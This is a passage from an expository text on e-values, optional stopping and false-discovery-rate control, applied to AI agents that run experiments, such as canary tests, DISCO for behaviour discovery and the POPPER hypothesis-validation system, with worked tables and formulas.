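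A poor guess about the bias reduces power but does not cause more false positives. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time and the agent bets on 0.6, its wealth has almost no tendency to grow and could easily stay below 20 for thousands of flips. The agent can guard against this by splitting its initial dollar between many guesses, but that can reduce power too. If it spreads the dollar evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1, the same 60 heads leave it with only 0.9 dollars, because most of the money was bet on biases far from 0.6.

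Past experience can narrow the guesses. Johari and colleagues spread their bets according to how large effects usually are, and found that this shortened experiments in an analysis of over 40,000 past A/B tests. The spread does not have to be very accurate. In their simulations, an error of a factor of ten made the average test less than 5% longer, and an error of a factor of a thousand doubled its length.

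When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, such as a fair coin's, a bet spread in this way is also a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Grünwald and colleagues show that most Bayes factors are not e-values when the null hypothesis allows several distributions, so not every Bayes factor allows free stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, calls their immunity to stopping rules folklore that holds only under specific conditions. An agent that switches from p-values to Bayes factors may therefore still produce too many false positives.

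### Combining e-values from several tests

If an agent runs several experiments on the same hypothesis, it can multiply their e-values. In betting terms, it stakes the money it has after each experiment on the next. Suppose three experiments give e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7. Their product is 22.4, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, although no single result would be. The agent can look at the first two results before deciding whether to run the third experiment.

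Multiplying e-values requires each one to have an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results. Vovk and Wang imagine a series of laboratories, each ensuring that its e-value is valid given the previous laboratories' results. A properly run experiment on new data meets this condition, but a second analysis of old data usually does not. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, an e-value equals 5 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. An agent that computes it twice from the same data and multiplies the results gets 25 with probability 1/5, so it rejects a true null hypothesis 20% of the time.

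Averaging works even when the e-values come from the same data, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, regardless of how the e-values depend on each other. In the example, averaging the two copies gives 5, which is the right answer. An agent can therefore analyse one dataset in ten ways and average the e-values, provided it chose the analyses and their weights before looking at the data. An average of valid p-values, by contrast, is not generally a valid p-value.

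The drawback of averaging is that it dilutes strong evidence. If one analysis gives an e-value of 100 and the other nine give 0, the average is only 10. Vovk and Wang prove that no method that treats all the e-values alike can yield more evidence than the average when we don't know how the e-values depend on each other.

### Turning p-values into e-values

Most statistical software returns p-values, and agents are more used to them than to e-values. In *POPPER*, a talk on a system in which agents validate a hypothesis through successive tests, Jin (2025) reported that language models were good at producing valid p-values but not e-values directly. The system therefore has the models produce p-values and converts them to e-values.

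The conversion formula is called a p-to-e calibrator. A common choice is

e = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of e is the area under this curve, which is exactly 1. Vovk and Wang prove that any non-negative decreasing function with an area of at most 1 is a valid calibrator, and that no calibrator can give more than 1/p.

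| p-value | e-value with κ = 0.5 | With the best κ for that p-value | Upper limit, 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 53 | 1,000 |
| 0.000625 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |

With κ = 0.5, a single test needs p ≤ 0.000625 to reach an e-value of 20, which is 80 times stricter than the usual 0.05. The third column is only a bound, because picking κ after seeing the p-value makes the e-value invalid. An agent that fixed κ = 0.17 beforehand could reject at p ≤ 0.0032, but a p-value of 0.5 would reduce its wealth by 70%, compared with 29% for κ = 0.5.

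A more extreme calibrator gives an e-value of 20 if p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise. It loses no power in a single test, because it rejects exactly when the ordinary test does. But one p-value of 0.06 reduces the wealth to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. With κ = 0.5, the agent gives up power in the first test to keep its wealth above zero for the second. If four tests on new data each give p = 0.05, their e-values multiply to 25, which is enough to reject. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the wealth.

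A calibrator cannot correct an invalid p-value. If an agent watches an ordinary p-value during an experiment, stops when it looks good and then converts it to an e-value, the e-value is inflated. Calibrated e-values let the agent choose freely whether to run another test, but it needs an e-process that runs throughout the experiment if it also wants to choose when to end a test.

### What the freedom to stop costs

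A test designed for one fixed sample size has at least as much power at that size as a test that also allows stopping at other times. How much power the agent loses depends on how it builds the e-value. Grünwald and colleagues consider a two-sided test of whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero. The ordinary test rejects when the z-statistic is beyond ±1.96. An e-value based on a likelihood ratio, like the one for the coin, can reject at about ±2.72 if the analyst tunes it to the expected sample size. A standard Bayes factor with 100 observations would reject only at about ±3.3.

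| Method at the 5% level | What the agent may do | z-statistic needed | Data needed to reject, for the same observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Look once, at a planned time | 1.96 | 1× |
| Pocock's design | Look at five planned times | 2.41 | 1.5× |
| Likelihood-ratio e-value | Look and stop at any time | about 2.72 | 1.9× |
| Calibrated p-value, κ = 0.5 | Look once, then add more tests | 3.42 | 3× |

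A team that can commit to five looks should therefore prefer Pocock's design to an e-value. The calibrated p-value is a poor choice for a single experiment, since it needs the most data and doesn't allow early stopping. In simulations that combined up to 10,000 observations, Vovk and Wang similarly found that multiplying likelihood ratios gave more evidence than merging the p-values and calibrating the result, even when they chose the best κ for the calibrator in hindsight.

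The last column of the table overstates how much data e-values usually need, because a sequential test can stop early. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) compared sequential and ordinary tests of whether a variable is related to an outcome once other variables are taken into account. The sequential tests required planning for a larger maximum sample, but on average they used no more data than the ordinary tests, and sometimes less. Grünwald and colleagues found that their sequential version of the t-test, a standard test of a mean, also needed about as much data in practice as the ordinary one.

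Johari and colleagues prove that when the effect size is unknown in advance, a sequential test can match the power of an ordinary test with a much smaller average sample. If the effect turns out to be huge, the sequential test stops almost at once, while the ordinary test still has to collect its full sample. The proof assumes very large samples and a very strict α, so the advantage may be smaller in a typical study. All three researchers had ties to Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software. The method has been used heavily on a commercial platform that introduced it in January 2015 and serves thousands of clients.

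E-values and clinical-trial methods differ less than the table suggests. Some trial designs let researchers change the sample size and the number of stages in response to the data, without specifying beforehand how. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves that the methods behind these designs are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values that arrive in sequence, so a regulator who accepts one has little mathematical reason to reject the other.

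### Agents that run their own experiments

In a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*, Lindon, who works at Netflix, proposed using these methods to govern agents that run experiments. His main example is the canary test, in which a company installs new software on a small random group of devices and compares them with devices running the old version. If performance drops, the company cancels the release, and engineers have to find the lines of code responsible. Lindon suggests that an agent could do this by forming a hypothesis, changing the code and running another canary test, repeating these steps until it has fixed the problem.

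Within each canary test, an e-process would let the agent stop as soon as it had enough evidence that the new version was better or worse. Speed matters because faulty software harms users for as long as it stays on their devices. A single canary test may also track hundreds of related measures, and the agent may test any number of hypotheses. Lindon would therefore add methods that control the false discovery rate, such as e-BH, which uses e-values. He would also merge e-values from different experiments.

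Canary tests are well suited to e-values because each one collects new data from randomly assigned devices. No matter how the agent picked its latest code change, the next e-value can still be valid given all the earlier results. Combining e-values needs more care because each code change raises a new hypothesis. If the e-values for five different changes multiply to 20, the agent can reject the hypothesis that none of the changes had an effect, but it doesn't learn which ones did.

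Lindon calls formal statistical guarantees the only protection available. That seems too strong, because replication on new data also exposes many chance findings. His article argues for the approach but reports no trial of an agent using it.

Researchers have also tested e-processes for monitoring the agent itself. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from the null hypothesis that an agent's current run will end in a correct answer. A separate model scores each step, and evidence against that hypothesis grows when the scores look more like those of failed runs than of successful ones. On one dataset, stopping suspicious runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

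Sadhuka and colleagues estimated their likelihood ratios from earlier runs. Ville's inequality requires an exact e-process, so they could not rely on it to justify raising the alarm at 1/α. They set the threshold using a separate collection of runs whose outcomes they knew. An agent that estimates its own likelihood ratios when analysing data cannot rely on the inequality's guarantee either, even if it calls the result an e-value.

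### Choosing among analyses

E-values allow optional stopping, which means deciding whether to continue after looking at the results so far. They don't allow an agent to choose which e-value to report after seeing the data. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin 100 times and only then decides which bias it "would have" bet on. The most profitable choice is the proportion of heads it just saw, and on average this hindsight bet appears to turn $1 into about $13. If the agent keeps flipping and chooses again in hindsight at each look, its apparent wealth is certain to pass $20 eventually, just as an ordinary p-value rechecked at each look is certain to fall below 0.05.

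Choosing between analyses causes the same problem. An agent might compute ten valid e-values from one dataset, each with a different outcome or rule for excluding participants, and report the largest. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, but the expected value of the largest can be much higher. Averaging the ten would solve this if the agent had listed the analyses beforehand, but agents rarely do.

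An agent can change its analysis as often as it likes, as long as it commits to each bet before seeing the observation it is betting on. Committing first is easy in a canary test, where the next data do not exist yet. It is much harder when a researcher gives the agent a finished dataset, as in the simulated employment trials, because once the agent has opened the whole file, it has no unseen observations left to bet on.

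## Controlling the share of false findings across many hypotheses

An e-value lets an agent stop at any time while testing one hypothesis. If the agent tests fifty hypotheses, a few will still look true by chance, so it needs a rule for which ones to report. Statisticians have several such rules. They all limit errors within a family of tests, so someone has to know which tests belong to the family.

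### Ten tests and three answers

Suppose an agent tests ten hypotheses and gets the p-values 0.0008, 0.004, 0.011, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.13, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.88. Without correction, six are significant at the 0.05 level.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, K. Here each p-value must be at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005, and two pass. Each true null hypothesis has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the expected number of false positives across all ten tests is at most 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most 0.05. This holds however the tests are related, because expected values add whether or not the tests are independent.

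The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate (FDR). The agent sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/K. It then rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni threshold, 10 tests | BH threshold, 10 tests | BH threshold, 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
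| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

With ten tests, BH keeps five findings. Its thresholds come from an estimate of the share of findings that chance can account for. If all ten null hypotheses were true, an average of 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 p-values would fall at or below 0.024. The agent found five, so chance can account for about 0.24/5, or 4.8%, of them. Including the sixth finding would raise this estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, over the limit.

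### Forty tests that nobody logged

Suppose the agent had also run 40 other tests, all with p-values above 0.05, and left them out of its log. They might have come from abandoned scripts, or from a second agent that returned only its best result. The true family then has 50 tests, and the last column of the table gives the correct thresholds. BH keeps only the finding with p = 0.0008.

The five p-values are the same as before, but 50 tests would produce an average of 1.2 p-values at or below 0.024 by chance alone, which is 24% of the five. Even one missing test can change the result. With 11 tests, the fourth and fifth p-values are slightly above their thresholds, so BH keeps three findings.

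The correction is therefore only as reliable as the record of tests. Software can keep that record better than human memory can, but an agent's summary is a poor substitute for the execution log because it is most likely to omit tests with null results.

### Tests that share data

If the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure run at level α limits the false discovery rate to αK₀/K, where K is the number of hypotheses tested and K₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. An agent that analyses one dataset many times is not running independent tests. If a trial happens to assign healthier people to the treatment group, earnings, employment and psychological distress may all look better there. Overlapping subgroups share participants, and when several treatments are compared with one control group, anything unusual about that group affects every comparison.

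BH keeps its guarantee when the p-values have a form of positive dependence called PRDS, according to the results reviewed in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020). Roughly, PRDS means that a larger p-value for one true null hypothesis never makes large p-values elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics with positive correlations satisfy this condition. The condition probably fails when an agent tests whether a programme raises employment and whether it raises benefit claims, since the two outcomes tend to move in opposite directions.

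If nothing is known about the dependence, the FDR of BH can be higher than α by a factor of up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K,

which is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for a thousand. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides α by this factor and then runs BH, which makes it valid under any dependence. In the example it keeps only one of the ten findings, fewer than Bonferroni, which is also valid under any dependence. Benjamini–Yekutieli has the looser threshold only at ranks above the correction factor, so it suits searches that produce many discoveries.

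Dependence also changes what an FDR of 5% means for a single dataset. If an agent tests 18 outcomes that are near-copies and the treatment does nothing, BH will report no findings in about 95% of datasets and up to 18 false ones in the rest. The share of false findings still averages about 5% across datasets, but a user with one of the bad datasets will see a long, consistent list of false effects.

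### Deciding on each hypothesis as it arrives

BH requires all the p-values before it produces any decisions, but an agent usually needs an answer on one hypothesis before it chooses the next. Online testing means deciding on each hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow.

The usual approach, alpha-investing, gives the agent a small initial budget of permitted error, called "wealth". The agent draws on this wealth for each test, using an amount that depends on the threshold it chooses. Each rejected null hypothesis adds some wealth back. This is reasonable because a longer list of findings can contain more false ones without their share exceeding 5%.

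Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a rule of this kind called LORD, short for "Levels based On Recent Discovery". The threshold for test t is

α(t) = γ(t)W₀ + (α − W₀) × [sum of γ(t − τ) over all earlier discoveries],

where W₀ is the initial wealth and τ is the time of a discovery. The weights γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on add up to 1 and shrink with time, beginning with 0.054, 0.012 and 0.010. Each discovery therefore gives a large boost to the next test and smaller boosts to later ones.

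In Sargsyan's example, an agent tries five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. The example uses α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.005 and illustrative p-values.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Decision | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery | 0.0497 |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | None | 0.0473 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery | 0.0917 |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | None | 0.0888 |
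| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | None | 0.0879 |

The second result would have passed an uncorrected test. Both discoveries had tiny p-values, so LORD lost nothing here compared with BH. LORD does much worse on the ten p-values from the earlier example. With the same settings and the p-values in the order listed, the first threshold is 0.00027, so the first p-value, 0.0008, fails. LORD earns back no wealth and rejects none of the ten.

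A long run of true null hypotheses makes this worse. The table below shows the threshold at different points and the resulting power to detect an effect that an ordinary test at 0.05 would detect 80% of the time.

| Situation | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| LORD, first test | 0.00027 | 20% |
| LORD, second test, after a discovery | 0.0025 | 41% |
| LORD, 100th test, no discoveries yet | 0.0000021 | 3% |
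| LORD, 1,000th test, no discoveries yet | 0.00000019 | 0.8% |
| Bonferroni, 100 planned tests | 0.0005 | 25% |

An agent that starts by testing a hundred false hypotheses is almost unable to recognise a true one afterwards. It would have done far better to plan a hundred tests and use Bonferroni. A larger W₀ helps early on but reduces the reward for each discovery in this version of LORD. Order also matters, so the agent should begin with the hypotheses it thinks are most likely to be right.

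In Sargsyan's simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%, while LORD kept it near 1%, well below the 5% target. Sargsyan used a conservative version of LORD. A later variant, LORD++, gives later tests a larger error allowance for each discovery after the first.

LORD's guarantee also requires the p-values for true null hypotheses to be independent of the other p-values. Sargsyan's design meets this requirement by testing each hypothesis on a separate part of the validation data, but with 2,000 participants and ten hypotheses, that leaves 200 participants per test. An agent that reuses all 2,000 participants has more data for each test, but LORD's proof no longer applies.

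### BH for e-values

Wang and Ramdas found a version of BH that needs no assumption about dependence. Their procedure, e-BH, takes one e-value per hypothesis, sorts them from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K/(αk),

and rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. This is the same as running BH on the reciprocals 1/e, as *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) points out.

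Wang and Ramdas consider a researcher who wants to know which of K traders are skilful. The null hypothesis for each trader is that they make no profit on average. If a trader starts with one dollar and reinvests everything, their final wealth is an e-value. Suppose there are ten traders, α is 0.05, and the three richest end up with 150, 120 and 80 dollars, while the rest have at most 30. To be declared skilful, one trader alone would need at least 200 dollars, two would need at least 100 each, and three would need at least 67 each. All three therefore pass, although none would have passed alone. The guarantee holds even if the traders copy each other's trades.

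To prove this, let R be the number of rejections. Every rejected hypothesis has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αe/K. Each false finding adds 1/R to the false share, and therefore at most αe/K. The false share is then at most the sum of αe/K over the K₀ true null hypotheses. By definition, each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most αK₀/K. As with averaging e-values, this holds however the e-values are related.

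An agent that runs several experiments at once can use this flexibility to shift effort towards the promising ones and stop them all at any time. Ramdas and colleagues explain that e-BH still controls the FDR if the evidence for each hypothesis comes from an e-process, which is valid no matter when the agent stops.

With e-values, the agent can also report only some of its findings, since a user may want just those that are interesting or easy to explain. Any set of S findings keeps the guarantee if each has an e-value of at least K/(αS). The analogous rule for p-values has a weaker guarantee. Wang and Ramdas cite a bound of α(1 + log(1/α)), or 20% for α = 0.05, under a condition close to PRDS. An agent that runs BH and then puts one selected finding in the headline gets neither guarantee, because BH's 5% bound applies to the whole list.

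E-BH loses a lot of power if the agent has only p-values and must convert them. With the calibrator 0.5/√p, the ten p-values from the earlier example become e-values of at most 17.7. E-BH rejects nothing, because it needs one e-value of at least 200, two of at least 100 or five of at least 40. If the distribution of the e-values under the null hypothesis is known, the agent can "boost" them, and Wang and Ramdas say that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in stylised settings. Even a tenfold boost would not lead to any rejections here. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that both BH and Benjamini–Yekutieli are special cases of e-BH, but an agent with ordinary p-values and positively dependent tests should use BH.

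The limit on the FDR rises in proportion to the average e-value of the true null hypotheses. If that average is 1.2 instead of 1, the limit rises from 5% to 6%, which most users could accept. Choosing the bet after seeing the data is much more damaging. The hindsight bet on the coin paid about 13 dollars on average, and e-values with that average would raise the limit to 65%.

### Findings that an agent proposes as it goes

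In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied e-BH to agents that invent their own hypotheses. The agents looked for patterns in another AI model's behaviour, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English, or situations in which it draws mostly right-handed people. A few striking examples do not establish such a pattern, because it is a statistical claim.

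Madras and colleagues first tried five methods in which a language model looks for patterns and reports them without any statistical test. The simplest asked the target model to describe itself. The most elaborate, the investigator agent, chose its queries based on earlier answers and kept a research log. No list of the target models' true behaviours exists, so the researchers tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. A true null hypothesis gives a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so they estimated the number of false findings by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. Averaged over the tasks, the estimated FDR was at least 40% for all five methods, and they report values as high as about 95%.

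The first remedy was to apply e-BH at the end. The agent used half of its queries to find candidates and the other half to test them, then converted each p-value to an e-value. With a target FDR of 10%, the average FDR fell to 2% or less on the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. The agent made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

Some of the power is lost because e-BH requires K to be fixed in advance. An agent with 900 queries in batches of 30 can test at most 30 hypotheses, so K has to be 30. If it ends up testing only ten, every threshold is three times higher than it would have been with K = 10. Using the actual number would break the proof, which requires K to be constant. An agent might stick with its first hypothesis when the early results look good and move on to many others when they don't. K would then be small when a true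 null hypothesis had a large e-value by luck, and the lower threshold would make a false finding more likely.

The DISCO method restricts the agent so that e-BH can use the actual number of hypotheses tested. In each round, the agent chooses a new hypothesis or one already under test and sends a batch of new queries to the target model. The software computes a p-value, converts it to an e-value and multiplies it into the running product for that hypothesis. A hypothesis is frozen once its product reaches a ceiling (50 in the main experiments) or after three rounds. When the queries run out, the software applies e-BH with K set to the number of hypotheses tested.

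The agent also has to choose its next hypothesis without seeing the target model's answers. It sees only the earlier hypotheses, how many rounds each has had, and a rough band for each running total, for example below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or above 50. The exact total within a band therefore cannot influence how many more hypotheses the agent tests. The null distribution of the p-values also has to be known, and the target model must stay the same and keep no memory of earlier queries.

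With only two bands, below the ceiling and above it, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ αE + K̄P,

where E is the highest average e-value, over the permitted numbers of rounds, of true null hypotheses that stay below the ceiling. P is the probability that a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and K̄ is the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test. For α = 0.05 and K̄ = 30, a cautious calibrator with a ceiling of 200 gives a limit of 5.2%. A more aggressive calibrator with a ceiling of 50 gives 12%, mostly because some true null hypothesis is more likely to reach the ceiling. To guarantee 5%, the software runs e-BH at a stricter level.

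The main experiments used a different guarantee, computed after each run from the number of hypotheses and rounds. It limits the FDR to 10% if no true null hypothesis reached the ceiling, which Madras and colleagues expected to hold about 97% of the time. Counting the other 3% as complete failures raises the overall limit to roughly 13%.

All the methods in the table had the same number of queries. The target for the corrected methods was 10%.

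| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no test | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Round-by-round testing, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Round-by-round testing, no FDR control | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the otherwise similar method with a fixed K. A stricter estimate, which counts every pattern with a replication p-value above 0.05 as false, still puts DISCO's FDR at 2% to 3%. Limiting what the agent could see did not reduce what it found. Another version of DISCO, which let the agent see the exact evidence but gave a weaker guarantee, made 5.3 true discoveries on the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with three bands.

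The method in the last row of the table reported any hypothesis whose e-value exceeded 1/α, without correcting for how many it had tested, and it did about as well as DISCO. In this setting, most of the improvement seems to have come from testing each pattern on new queries, with FDR control adding little. This is probably because many of the agents' guesses were right, which keeps the share of false findings low. In a separate simulation where real patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded every FDR target, while DISCO met them. A user who doesn't know how good the agent's guesses are would be safer with the correction.

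The results were also uneven across tasks. When the agent had to find which visual patterns a model could mirror correctly, DISCO averaged only one true discovery per run, while the untested investigator agent averaged more than two, along with many false ones. On the handedness task, four of the five methods that added e-BH at the end had an estimated FDR between 17% and 29%, well over the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were worded too loosely to test properly. If the second test examines a slightly different claim from the first, no correction can help.

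An agent using DISCO can't reuse data or revise a hypothesis halfway through, and Madras and colleagues list both as open problems. DISCO therefore doesn't suit an agent that has to keep reusing one finished dataset.

### Who defines the family

BH works on any list of p-values, so whoever chooses the list can make findings easier or harder to keep. Leaving out failures makes them easier to keep, as the forty unlogged tests showed, and so does adding successes. Suppose the agent adds 13 tests of effects that nobody doubts, such as taller people weighing more, to the original ten, and all 13 have tiny p-values. The sixth finding, p = 0.041, now has rank 19 out of 23 and a threshold of 0.0413, so it passes. The average share of false findings across the whole list is still at most 5%, but most of the findings are now the obvious ones, and the false share among the rest is higher.

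An agent can use either trick without intending to deceive. It has to decide whether its family of tests is those in the final table, those of one outcome, or all those it has run since it opened the file, and each choice is defensible.

Even a complete and accurate log isn't enough when the data influenced which tests the agent ran. Suppose a treatment has no effect in any of ten separate subgroups. The agent plots all ten, notices the three with the largest differences and tests only those. It logs all three tests and applies the Bonferroni threshold for three, 0.0167. But the smallest of the three p-values is also the smallest of all ten, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.0167)^10, or 15%. If the agent had picked the three from a hundred subgroups, the chance would be 81%.

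Gunsilius and colleagues found this problem in real agents. The agents corrected for multiple comparisons, but this did not restore the validity of the analysis they reported, because they had chosen the family of tests after seeing the data. A corrected p-value in an agent's report therefore deserves less trust than the same p-value from a study that listed its tests beforehand, even if the arithmetic is right.

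One solution is to correct for every analysis the agent could have run, whether or not it ran it. For example, ten two-way choices allow 1,024 analyses, and a Bonferroni correction over all of them is valid however the agent picks. The correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00005, which takes about four times as much data to reach for the same observed effect. Wang and Ramdas show that an agent can also shortlist hypotheses by any method, including by looking at their e-values, if it then runs e-BH on the shortlist at the level α × (length of the shortlist)/K, where K is the number of original hypotheses. Both approaches need a complete list of the possibilities, which nobody can write for an agent that is free to define new outcomes and subgroups in code.

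Testing each hypothesis on data that wasn't used to choose it removes the need for such a list. DISCO does this with new queries. The family is then every hypothesis the agent submitted for testing, which the software can count.

The family of hypotheses can also extend beyond one run. If a user runs an agent on twenty datasets with no real effects, and each run controls its FDR at 5%, the chance that at least one run produces a finding can reach 64%. If the user keeps only that run, its log will include every test and a correctly applied correction, but the finding will still be false.

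## POPPER: validating a hypothesis by a sequence of falsification tests

DISCO can test a claim about a model's behaviour by sending the model more queries. Many scientific hypotheses are too broad for this. For example, no dataset directly records whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use to signal to each other. A biologist would check several consequences of the hypothesis, such as whether ZAP70 and IL-2 are active in the same tissues, and weigh the results together. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) presents POPPER, in which agents choose the consequences, test them one after another and combine the results into one verdict.

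POPPER is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis, and refuting it counts in favour of the user's hypothesis. This is closer to ordinary significance testing than to Popper's philosophy, because POPPER cannot refute the hypothesis the user proposed.

### From a sentence to a verdict

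The user supplies a hypothesis in plain language, a collection of datasets, a threshold α and a maximum number of tests. A design agent then proposes a sub-hypothesis, a measurable implication of the user's hypothesis, for POPPER to test in its place. The agent sees the hypothesis, a description of the datasets, and the earlier tests with their p-values, but not the full data. For GRAP2, another gene that might regulate IL-2, it proposed testing whether GRAP2 and IL-2 expression (how active each gene is) are correlated across tissues, with no correlation as the null sub-hypothesis.

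Before submitting a proposal, the design agent checks whether the null sub-hypothesis would hold if the gene did not regulate IL-2, whether the test repeats an earlier one, and whether the available data are sufficient to answer the question. A second language model, the relevance checker, then scores the test's relevance to the main hypothesis from 0.1 to 1.0. The GRAP2 correlation test scored 0.8 and passed. A later proposal, to compare GRAP2 expression in tissues with high and low IL-2, scored 0.6, so the checker rejected it and the design agent had to propose another. Rejected proposals leave the evidence unchanged, which is fair because no agent has run them on the data.

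An execution agent carries out the approved test. It writes and runs Python code, reads the output, fixes errors, chooses a suitable statistical test and returns one p-value. The software's example settings allow three retries if the code fails. For GRAP2, the agent shuffled the IL-2 values 999 times and found a correlation at least as strong as the real one in about 3% of the shuffles, which gave p = 0.031.

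The software converts this p-value to an e-value with a p-to-e calibrator. The published logs use κ = 0.5, so the e-value is 0.5/√p, or 2.84. The software multiplies each new e-value into a running product. If the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α = 0.1, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the user's hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, unless it has used up its tests. The product for the GRAP2 hypothesis was 9.9 after three tests and 20.9 after the fourth, so the hypothesis passed.

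The table shows what it takes to reach 10. The last column is for a run in which one test succeeds and all the others return p = 1.

| Number of tests | p-value needed if all tests give the same one | p-value needed from the one successful test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.00063 |
| 3 | 0.0539 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 0.0791 | 0.000039 |
| 5 | 0.0995 | 0.0000098 |

POPPER can therefore validate a hypothesis with five borderline results, none of them significant at the 0.05 level. That is legitimate if each result comes from new data. But an agent that starts with several useless tests then needs an extremely small p-value to validate the hypothesis.

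When a run ends without reaching the threshold, another language model writes a summary, and its prompt requires it to conclude that the hypothesis is false. This requirement is a mistake because the run has only failed to find enough evidence, and in the evaluation POPPER missed about four in ten true hypotheses.

### The ZAP70 example

Huang and colleagues publish the p-values from a run on ZAP70. The factors below come from the formula 0.5/√p.

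| Round | Question | p-value | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 expression correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do genetic variants that affect ZAP70 expression also affect the IL-2 pathway in immune cells? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
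| 4 | Do people with rare variants of ZAP70 differ in immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The published total is 30.78, and the small difference comes from rounding the p-values. The factor of 0.5 in the third round does not appear in the paper. Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records a failed test and moves on, and their pseudocode leaves such tests out of the product. But that would make the total 61.5, and only counting the failed test as p = 1 gives the published figure.

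A full log for a third gene, LCP2, suggests how this happened. In the first round, the execution agent looked at an abbreviated list of genes, wrongly concluded that LCP2 was missing from the dataset, and reported a default p-value of 1 for the test it had not run. The software treated this as a real p-value and halved the product. The final LCP2 total of 22.68 also includes that factor. Giving up and reporting p = 1 therefore lowers the product, whereas, according to the pseudocode, code that keeps crashing would leave it unchanged.

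Both totals for ZAP70 are well above 10, so the conclusion is the same. Penalizing failures is still safer, because an agent that can abandon tests without penalty can drop those with disappointing results. If it dropped every test with p above 0.25, where the factor is below 1, the average factor under a true null hypothesis would be 1.25 instead of 1. Over five tests, the limit on the Type I error rate would rise from 10% to about 30%.

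### The theorem and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, POPPER validates a false hypothesis with probability at most α, however many tests it runs. They call the assumptions implication, sequential information and optional stopping.

Implication means that if the main null hypothesis is true, every null sub-hypothesis is also true. For example, if ZAP70 has no influence on IL-2, implication requires that its expression not correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes. POPPER needs results that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. If ZAP70 regulates IL-2, it must be active in cells that make IL-2, but finding it there is weak evidence because many genes that do not regulate IL-2 are active there too. Even the correlation test does not strictly satisfy implication, since two genes can correlate because both are active in immune tissue. Huang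 and colleagues say only that the language model and the relevance checker satisfy the implication assumption approximately.

The sequential information condition, which is the usual one for multiplying e-values, requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given the data used in earlier rounds. To meet it, the agents must choose the sub-hypothesis and the analysis without looking at the data used for the test, though they may use the results of earlier rounds.

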